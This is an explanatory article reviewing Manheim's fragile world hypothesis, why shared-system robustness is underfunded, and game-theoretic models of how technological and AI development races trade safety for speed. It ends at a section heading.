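# Technological races that put economic growth before systemic safety, and how international interdependence raises the risk

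## The claim and the terms it uses

In a technological race, competitors gain an extra reward for arriving before their rivals, which gives each of them a reason to speed up. Companies race for patents and new markets, and governments race for industries and weapons they expect to matter. What they build often becomes part of systems that many people share, such as power grids, payment networks, the food supply and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Economists, engineers and researchers of global catastrophes have all asked whether racers take enough care of those systems.

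David Manheim argues in the conclusion of *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (*Futures*, 2020) that companies, states and regions may each gain from "technological races that promote economic growth over systemic safety and robustness", but that these races are dangerous because international systems increasingly depend on one another. The claim is about technology in general. AI is its largest current case, though Manheim's examples are mostly farms, car parts and computer operating systems.

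Almost the same sentence appears in an earlier draft, Manheim's *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), where he gave the economic reason that an economy produces too much complexity without intervention. Neither version includes much argument specifically about races. Manheim wrote the paper to extend a hypothesis about dangerous inventions, and most of it concerns why people spend too little on reliability and how failures spread. Most of the support for the part of the claim about races therefore has to come from other sources.

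### From a deadly invention to a fragile whole

Manheim set out to extend a hypothesis from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. For example, an atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but physicists could not have known beforehand that a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery would not be enough. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In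 that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from doing forbidden things, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would choose mass destruction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

Manheim added that white and gray balls can become dangerous as they accumulate, even if no one draws a black ball. New technologies build on older ones, so the whole system depends on a growing number of parts, and the failure of one part can cause many others to fail. Manheim replaced the urn with a robot that explores a landscape for rewards. The robot may dig so carelessly that the ground caves in, even if it avoids every trap.

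Bostrom's own typology includes a similar case, a worse version of global warming in which a great many actors each do slight damage and the total is devastating. But a driver's emissions add to warming from the first litre of fuel, whereas a farmer who buys a better tractor may harm nobody until something the tractor needs stops working. Preventive policing might catch someone with a home-made bomb, but it does nothing to reduce fragility. For that, Manheim recommends deliberate investment in technologies that promote resilience. Atoosa Kasirzadeh later proposed a comparable idea for AI alone. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises it, AI-induced weaknesses build up slowly in economic and political structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

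### Four premises

Manheim's sentence contains several claims at once. It needs all of the following:

1. Actors underfund system-wide robustness.
2. Races make that shortfall worse.
3. Interdependence enlarges the losses from a failure and weakens each actor's reason to take care.
4. The resulting losses can be catastrophic.

One can accept some of these and reject others. A monopolist with no rival in sight may still underfund robustness. A race could reward safety if customers could tell a safe product from an unsafe one and cared about the difference. Interdependence might even make companies more careful, since a manufacturer has good reason to inspect a supplier it relies on. The word "catastrophe" also needs a threshold. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough anchor. Bostrom's threshold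 for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Most of the failures that people study in supply chains and computer networks are far below either threshold.

### Two farms

Interdependence means that one actor's systems rely on the systems of others, across borders or sectors, to work. Manheim illustrates this by comparing past and modern farms. An efficient family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith to make horseshoes and plows, and draft animals. Losing any of these could eventually stop the work, but a farmer could often borrow from a neighbour, and one farm's bad luck seldom struck the next. A modern farm needs satellites for positioning, semiconductor plants to make the chips in its machinery, and an internet connection to remote servers that process its data. If those servers go down, a corn farm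 may not know where to water, or may lose control of its irrigation. A dairy farm may lose its stock records, which it kept on paper decades ago, and be unable to feed its cows. Manheim judged in 2020 that the danger was probably not yet critical, but that dependence was growing and farms could lose their backups.

He also gives a basic formula for a system that needs all N of its parts. If each part *i* fails independently with probability F*i*, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F1)(1 − F2)…(1 − FN). A farm with three essential inputs, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, has about a 3 per cent chance of stopping that year. With thirty such inputs the chance is about 26 per cent, even though each input is as reliable as before.

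The formula leaves out help from neighbours. On the old farm, a neighbour could help when something failed, but when a remote server fails, the neighbour has probably lost the same server. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a method. In a cascade, each failure causes the next, as when the server outage stops the feed orders and the lack of feed then stops milk production.

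Connection also protects people. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that it lets resources flow to local shortfalls, so that small shocks do less damage, but it also lets large failures spread. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when something fails or a shock arrives. A website that stores its data on two machines stays online when one breaks. Fragility is the opposite, where a small failure can cause a disproportionately large loss. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal, at a cost of billions of dollars in lost trade income. Systemic safety is a low chance that the failure of one part brings down the larger system on which many actors depend. A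 banking system has it if one bank can close without stopping everybody's payments. Robust parts do not guarantee systemic safety. Two hospitals that each keep an emergency generator may still lose power at the same time if both buy their fuel from the same depot.

### Races, ordinary competition and arms races

Two laboratories seeking the same patent are in a race, because the slower one may get nothing. Two bakeries in one town compete but are hardly in a race, since the one that opens a year later loses a year's sales but can still win customers with better bread. Most real cases lie somewhere between. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries deciding whether to pause the development of superintelligent AI, represents this difference with a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where being first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything. In *Prizes,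 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan treats the leading AI companies as competitors for a commercial prize that those arriving earlier are more likely to win.

Some scholars would reserve the word "race" for contests with a finish line. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition between the United States and China has no finish line and offers no lasting prize, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built on the same approach. This is a serious objection to the idea that a country must win whatever the consequences. It is a weaker objection to Manheim's claim, because a temporary lead, or even the expectation of one, is enough to make competitors hurry. Arbel and Tokson also argue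 that treating AI as a race encourages shortcuts on safety.

The term "arms race" has a narrower meaning. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which the military spending of two or more rival nations grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their military competition. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a standard example. Countries can therefore run a technological race without an arms race, for instance to adopt a new industrial technology first, or run an arms race with little new technology by building more ships of the types they already have.

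### Shared costs and private choices

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. In *Externalities*, an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, Thomas Helbling gives the example of a factory whose smoke lowers the quality of life of nearby residents while its owner counts only the factory's own costs. Externalities can also be good, as when one company's research helps others make discoveries.

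A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and one person's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Moya Chin, 2021) gives the example of public fireworks, which anyone within sight can watch. People usually underfund public goods, and Manheim considers the resilience of shared systems to be one.

Game theory describes how sensible individual choices can lead to a result nobody wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a prosecutor who separates two robbery suspects and offers each a deal. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, they fare worse than if both had kept silent. Two companies deciding whether to finish their safety tests before a launch can face the same problem. Each cell of the table gives company A's result first and company B's second,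 and higher numbers are better.

| | B finishes its tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B finishes its tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. A does better by rushing in both cases. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2, though both would have got 3 by testing. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. Such equilibria are not always bad, since drivers who all keep to the right are also in one. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds all competitors at once, would move both companies to 3, because neither would fall behind by obeying it.

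Only the order of the numbers matters, and not every race has this order. If two rushed launches would cause an accident worse for A than losing to B, then A does better to hold back when B rushes, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Manheim's claim therefore depends partly on how much each competitor would lose from a shared accident.

Hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not happened yet. (Disaster researchers, including Arnscheidt and colleagues, often use the word for the dangerous event itself.) Gan's example is a hazard of 1 per cent a month. Over a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12, which gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 per cent. Over ten years, the probability is about 70 per cent. In Gan's model, a company that speeds up keeps the advantage of arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard its speed adds,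 so the added danger is partly an externality.

### A modest claim and a strong one

The modest claim is that races and interdependence together raise the risk of very large losses. Manheim also proposed a much stronger claim, that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He presented this as a hypothesis and conceded that the failure of any one of its several assumptions would refute it, for example if new technologies came to favour robustness in all critical systems.

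Either claim could be true without the other. Races could raise the risk of collapse even for a civilisation that never collapses, just as speeding raises the risk of a crash even for drivers who never crash. The strong hypothesis could also hold without races, since a world without rivals could still go on trading robustness for efficiency. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a topic page on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a position in between, in which collapse is avoidable but may deserve as much concern as extinction, partly because rebuilding a technological society even once would be very difficult.

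Evidence for the modest claim does not establish the strong one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that showing an AI failure can spread does not show that people could neither stop it nor recover afterwards, which requires a separate argument. Manheim faced the same problem in his 2018 draft. He wrote that it seemed implausible that every self-sufficient group would die, even after a near-total collapse of food supplies, so his path to extinction also required a violent scramble for the remaining supplies.

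## Why the robustness of shared systems is underfunded

Manheim's argument for the first premise does not depend on a technological race. Engineers can almost always make a system safer, but beyond some point the next improvement costs more than it is worth. Manheim points out that a company judges that worth by its own potential losses, which cannot exceed everything it has. When its failure also stops other people's work, they bear the remaining losses. The company therefore buys less protection than everyone affected would want if they decided together.

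### What a company leaves out of the sum

Suppose a company runs a service that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in any year. A failure would cost the company 100 and everyone else 900. A safety measure costing 5 a year would remove the risk. On average the measure saves the company only 1 a year (1 per cent of 100), less than it costs, so the company declines it. But it saves the company and everyone else together 10 a year (1 per cent of 1,000), twice what it costs.

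Now suppose that the other 900 falls on nine companies, which lose 100 each. If all ten companies paid 0.5 a year, they could fund the measure and each would still gain 0.5. But each would do better by letting the other nine pay, because the measure protects it anyway. This is the usual difficulty with a public good, and it gets worse when millions of people benefit without knowing that they depend on the service.

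If a court made the company pay for all the damage, the measure's value to the company would rise from 1 to 10, but only if the company had the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies that could not pay what a court might order. In its model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does damage L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y, so if it is risk-neutral and liable for every accident, it minimises x + p(x)y. In the example above, a company with assets of less than 500 would still decline the measure, even if it were legally liable for the full 1,000.

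The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a measure costing 5 cuts the yearly risk of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the company is liable for every accident, the measure saves it 1 per cent of its assets a year, so the measure is worthwhile only if those assets exceed 500. Under the negligence rule, taking the measure frees the company from liability and saves it 2 per cent of its assets a year, so assets above 250 are enough.

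Insurance could also help, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses they would never have to bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as Texas did for oil and gas drillers in 2001. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of that study, reports that small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often afterwards, while large drillers hardly changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the market. This is good evidence that capped losses change behaviour. But drillers' accidents are mostly local, and insurers could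 check each driller's record. They would have much less information for pricing a failure that stops a whole country's payments.

Capped losses most weaken a company's incentive to pay for measures that contain a failure once it has started. If a failure would cause damage of 1,000, a company with assets of 100 gains nothing from a barrier that cuts the damage to 500, because it loses everything either way. Some theorists have shown that companies unable to pay for the damage they cause may, under certain conditions, take too much care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can never happen when care reduces only the size of the harm and not its probability. The exception is therefore little reason to expect companies to invest enough in systemic safety, which depends heavily on containment.

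### Efficiency against robustness

Spare capacity, duplicate suppliers and diverse designs cost money every day but are useful only in rare events. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company manages its online services, an extra step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one. The cost includes duplicate machines and the time of engineers who could have built new features instead. In the chapter's example, raising a service's availability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would cut the permitted downtime from almost nine hours a year to about 53 minutes. For a service with revenue of $1 million, the improvement would bring in another $900, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than that. The calculation includes the service's own revenue but not the losses an outage causes for anyone else.

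Diversity also has drawbacks. Manheim notes that programmers learn to merge pieces of code that do the same job, which makes software easier to maintain and probably removes some bugs. But any bug that remains then affects every part of the program that uses the merged code. In an ecosystem, several different species can often fill the same role, whereas a technical backup is usually a near copy of the original, so the same flaw may disable both.

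How much robustness is worth funding depends on how often things fail. *How connected is too connected?* (Vié and Morales, 2019) models an economy in which a producer with n partners makes 2n goods, but makes nothing if any of the n links in its group fails. If each link fails with probability p, expected output is 2n(1 − p)ⁿ. Going from 10 partners to 20 raises expected output from about 18 to 33 when p is 1 per cent, but lowers it from about 7 to 5 when p is 10 per cent. The model is very simple, with no spare parts or substitute partners, but it shows how a design that is efficient when failures are rare can become a poor one when they are more common.

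### Visible gains and unseen failures

Those calm years also make it hard to tell a prudent company from a lucky one. In the first example, a company that declines the safety measure for ten years has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If none occurs, it will have saved 50, and its managers will look better than those of a competitor that paid for the measure. Nobody can point to the accident that the competitor avoided. A new product, by contrast, has users and sales figures, and the chance to reach the market first makes it even more attractive.

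Google describes the same tension between its own teams. It judges product developers largely by how quickly they deliver, and reliability engineers by whether the service stays up. Teams used to decide informally how much testing to do, and could rarely prove that the decision reflected more than the engineers' negotiating skills. Google's remedy is an "error budget", based on a measure of reliability that both sides accept in advance. The budget makes a hidden risk visible within the company, but does not account for outsiders' losses.

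### Reliability that people do pay for

Customers pay for reliability when they can see it. Google's workplace services, such as business email, might have an external quarterly availability target of 99.9 per cent, a stricter internal target, and a contract that penalises Google for missing the external one. The penalties shift part of the customers' losses to Google, which can prevent them. Google set a lower target for YouTube after buying it in 2006, because the site mainly served consumers and rapid development mattered more.

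Providers have less incentive to improve a service that is already very reliable. As Google points out, someone whose phone works 99 per cent of the time cannot tell whether a service is available 99.99 or 99.999 per cent of the time. Contracts also protect only the people who sign them, so a company can claim a penalty when its email fails, but its own customers usually cannot.

Computer networks are a harder case for Manheim. Individual computers break constantly, yet networks keep running because engineers designed them to tolerate faults, and he concedes that this kind of distributed computing arguably improves both efficiency and robustness. He replies that engineers plan for the faults they expect and then economise on protection, for instance by keeping as few backups as the planned level of reliability allows, so a network can still be fragile when something unexpected happens. That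 is a fair warning about relying on past reliability, but networks remain a counterexample because they show that people have sometimes paid for a great deal of robustness in a shared system.

The losses to others may also be smaller than the example assumes. In *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*, Calvó López and Golub argue that whole economies adapt far more easily than individual companies because they have more possible substitutes. Their example is Germany, whose industry relied heavily on Russian gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Germany found other suppliers and used less gas. If others can adapt in this way, their loss in the example may be 200 rather than 900, and the company is then right to decline a measure that costs 5.

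### What models of supply chains conclude

Companies have their own good reasons to avoid disruption. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) cites a McKinsey estimate that a company's expected losses from supply disruptions over a decade average 42 per cent of one year's pretax earnings. Economists' models give different answers on whether these private reasons are strong enough.

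*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models companies that keep several suppliers for each essential input and pay to make those relationships more reliable. Suppose each company needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If each relationship works with probability x and a share r of companies can produce, a supplier delivers with probability xr. A company gets an input unless both suppliers fail, and it needs both inputs, so in a very long supply chain r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)². About 86 per cent of companies can produce when x is 85 per cent, but none can when x is 84 per cent.

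Elliott and colleagues call such an edge a precipice. They show that a planner seeking the greatest benefit for society would never leave a network there, but that companies seeking only their own profits can settle there under a range of conditions. At the precipice, a fire or strike at one supplier does little damage to the network because companies have backups. But a small shock that weakens every supply relationship at once, such as a slight fall in the availability of credit, can stop production across the network. This happens only where production is complex, with several essential inputs at many stages. In sufficiently productive networks, companies invest enough to stay away from the precipice.

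Grossman and colleagues found that companies can also invest too much in resilience. In their model, a company needs one input and can pay for a supplier at home, a supplier abroad, or both. Three effects separate its interests from society's:

- Customers benefit when the product stays on sale, and the company cannot charge them for all of that benefit, so it buys too little backup.
- Some of the profit from staying open comes from taking customers from rivals, which encourages it to buy too much.
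- Companies charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too few of them, and keeping more products available partly corrects this.

The balance depends on how customers respond to prices. If their sensitivity to each product's price is constant, as is commonly assumed, the first two effects cancel out. The third remains, so a government should subsidise backup suppliers, unless it can subsidise purchases directly. But for many consumer goods, demand becomes more sensitive as the price rises. The second effect is then larger than the first, and the best policy may be to tax backup suppliers. In simulations where the two countries had equal costs and risks, a tax was best when a 1 per cent rise in overall prices cut demand by 1.2 per cent, and a subsidy was best when it cut demand by 1.7 per cent.

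This result is a serious objection to any general claim that markets neglect resilience. It applies less well to systemic failures, because the model has no long supply chains through which one company's breakdown could stop another. A company also cannot take customers from its rivals if the power grid or payment network they all use is down.

*Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) models suppliers that must build capacity before they know how much buyers will want, and finds that they build less than a planner with the same information would. Building more lowers a supplier's costs, but competition passes part of the saving on to buyers who order at short notice. A supplier that builds too little, meanwhile, can raise its prices. Buyers could share the risk by ordering in advance, but in the model they order only enough to meet the lowest demand they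 might face.

The shortfall would exist even without rare disasters or risk aversion. Closing it would not require suppliers to prepare for every shock, since the planner would also leave some uncovered. The shortfall shrinks when more suppliers compete and when their goods are easier to substitute. Capponi and colleagues also acknowledge forces that push towards more robustness. Some companies keep spare capacity to discourage new competitors, and large buyers may spread their orders so that no supplier gains too much power over them.

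Governments could address these causes by subsidising capacity, giving tax breaks for advance orders or strengthening competition. Capponi and colleagues warn that officials may struggle to tell emergency capacity from other investment, and suggest concentrating on critical industries such as computer chips. *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains* adds that, where governments cannot subsidise ordinary purchases of inputs, support for resilience should be larger near the start of a supply chain than near its end, provided buyers' bargaining power does not increase along the chain.

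### When the premise holds

Manheim's first premise is strongest for systems whose failure would do far more damage than their operators could pay for, and would stop careful and careless users alike. Many of the people harmed would have no contract with the operator and no easy alternative. A regional power grid fits this description fairly well. The premise is much weaker for a company whose large customers monitor its reliability and can leave, or for one that would profit from staying open while its rivals were shut.

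Manheim also allows an exception if companies care more about systemic risks than their own interests require. In the first example, a manager who felt this way would have to persuade the owners to spend 5 a year for a benefit to them of 1.

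## How a race shifts effort from safety to speed

Companies would neglect the safety of shared systems even without a race, because much of the benefit of a safety measure goes to other people. A technological race gives them another reason, since they could spend the time and money on winning instead. A test that is well worth its price may not be worth a month's delay if a rival could win during that month. Manheim's second premise is that races therefore make this neglect worse.

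Most formal models of this problem are about AI, but their logic applies to any technology that rewards speed and carries a danger the competitors share. In most of them, a reward for speed reduces safety. Their results differ on how far safety falls and on whether fear of a catastrophe can stop a race.

### Safety as the price of winning

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with a payoff of 0. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity. Teams do not mind who wins when e is 0, and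 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s and the enmity between teams is e, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. With an enmity of 1, it does so 80 per cent of the time. If the two best teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

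Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. They thought the last case close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
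|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity or a larger μ always lowers the danger or leaves it unchanged. When μ is large, cutting corners gains a team little compared with skill. More teams usually raise the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

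In this model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. But when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

These results depend on a very simple race in which each team decides only once, so no team can wait for safety research to progress or respond to a rival's restraint. The model also combines two motives, the wish to win and the neglect of harm to others, which call for different remedies.

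### The prize for speed and the shared hazard

Gan separates these motives in a model of three AI companies, or "labs". The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and each lab chooses a fixed share for research on more capable AI. The larger that chosen share, the sooner the period ends.

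Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, and what they learn protects all later systems. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by almost two-thirds. But the world also spends longer with each dangerous system, which adds to the hazard. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from another month of delay "the value of a month", V. If V is 1 per cent, the reduction is 0.01.

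A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the labs as a group would accept it if V is at least r. The symbols have these meanings and values:

- N is the number of labs, which is 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent. A payoff that arrives a month later is worth that much less today.
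- κ measures how strongly the market rewards an early arrival. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with a probability of 55 per cent rather than a third.
- π is the share of the labs' combined value that goes to the winner alone, and is 0.5. The labs keep the other half whoever wins.

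If one lab delays by a month while the other two carry on, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 per cent. It loses another 0.25 per cent because the payoff arrives later. The hazard falls by only a third of V, because only one lab in three has slowed. The delay is therefore worthwhile for this lab only if V is at least three times the total loss of 2.75 per cent, or 8.25 per cent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. If a common rule slows all three labs together, the hazard falls by the full V and nobody's chance of winning changes, so a V of 0.25 per cent is enough to justify the delay.

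The gap between 8.25 and 0.25 has two sources. The externality, (N − 1)r, adds half a percentage point because a lab that slows down also makes its rivals safer but does not count their benefit. The contest for the prize, κ(N − 1)π, adds the other 7.5 points. The labs as a group gain nothing from that contest, since each can improve its chances only at the others' expense.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
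|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

At the three labs' racing pace, a month's delay by all of them would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, but none would gain by delaying alone. A more modest common rule would also help. If it could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7 per cent and the probability of catastrophe 47 per cent.

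The share of the danger that comes from the prize for speed depends on whether Gan removes the prize or the externality first. Removing the prize first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule achieves. Removing the externality first, by making each lab count in full the hazard that its own research adds, lowers the probability to 33 per cent and leaves 39 per cent of the improvement attributable to the prize. Averaging the two orders gives the prize a 65 per cent share. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of slowing down needs a benefit three times as large to make up for any loss, including a worse chance of the prize.

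All these inputs are illustrative. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the value of κ that produces this share. The model therefore shows how strong the reward for speed would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it is not evidence that real labs do.

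The externality matters more if the estimated danger is lower. If racing at full speed carries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that probability to about 4 per cent. The racing labs' hurdle is then only 1.7 per cent a month, and the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the improvement on average. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the labs would not choose the assumed pace at any value of κ.

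The common rule in the model is the best one for the labs but not necessarily for society, because Gan leaves out the benefits to customers and any losses a catastrophe would cause outside the labs.

The case for slowing down depends above all on delay making the technology safer. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra months, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down. The same condition applies to Manheim's broader claim. A power company that waits a year before installing new control software gains safety only if someone uses the year to test it.

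### More competitors, and restraint by one of them

Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to beat and reduces the share of the total hazard that each controls. Gan's calculations above assume that adding labs doesn't change the total hazard at any given pace. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, the labs may slow down somewhat as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

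Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

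They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical level, but makes it more dangerous when the number is above it.

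The two models differ on what to expect when one company slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its rivals to slow down too, but Gan's figures are less encouraging. If one of the three labs alone adopted the common rule's research share, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that binds everyone.

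The rivals can even speed up in response to small steps. Gan finds that this happens if the prize is worth less than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of labs. The threshold is three times for three labs and eight times for four.

Requiring labs to devote more computing power to safety helps, but competition undoes part of the gain. If every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. For this reason, Gan does not expect the safety audits in a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race.

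### When rivals can respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs choose one research share for the whole period. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms watch each other's progress and change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate g. A firm races by advancing at its full speed of 1, which is faster than g, and paces by keeping level with the threshold. A disaster is possible only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

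A firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
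- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but racing cannot.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The firms' profits grow faster by 0.5 when both race than when both pace. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms prefer a mutual race and so face no dilemma. The public may still face one, because the model leaves out losses to anyone but the firms.

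In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace but can still get stuck in a race. In the example, where the effective hazard is 0.9, permanent pacing from level positions at the threshold is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing 0.345, in units of its initial profit. But if a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that never does, it gains a safe interval only until the rival catches up, and it loses its lead. Slowing down is then worth 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing on. Once the effective hazard is above 1, even a short safe interval can be worth more than the lead, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

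The threat of a permanent race can also support restraint in the middle region. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other stops pacing. The threat works poorly if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys the new system, after a delay of L. A firm that races in secret can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. In the middle region, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. With a high effective hazard, pacing can survive any delay, but mutual racing also becomes a possible outcome.

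This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safest. The results differ because their teams decide only once, so learning that a rival is close can tempt a team to gamble but cannot help it enforce an agreement. Firms that can respond to each other can use the same information to detect a breach. Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about how to build more capable AI. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication falls short of this because it comes late, leaves some research private and also helps foreign competitors.

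Fudenberg and Koh's model makes cooperation easier in some respects than it would be in practice. Safety improves at a fixed rate without either firm spending anything on it, and both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Real companies could sincerely promise to stay below the limit of what they can control and still disagree about whether one had crossed it.

### Whether a worse catastrophe deters racers

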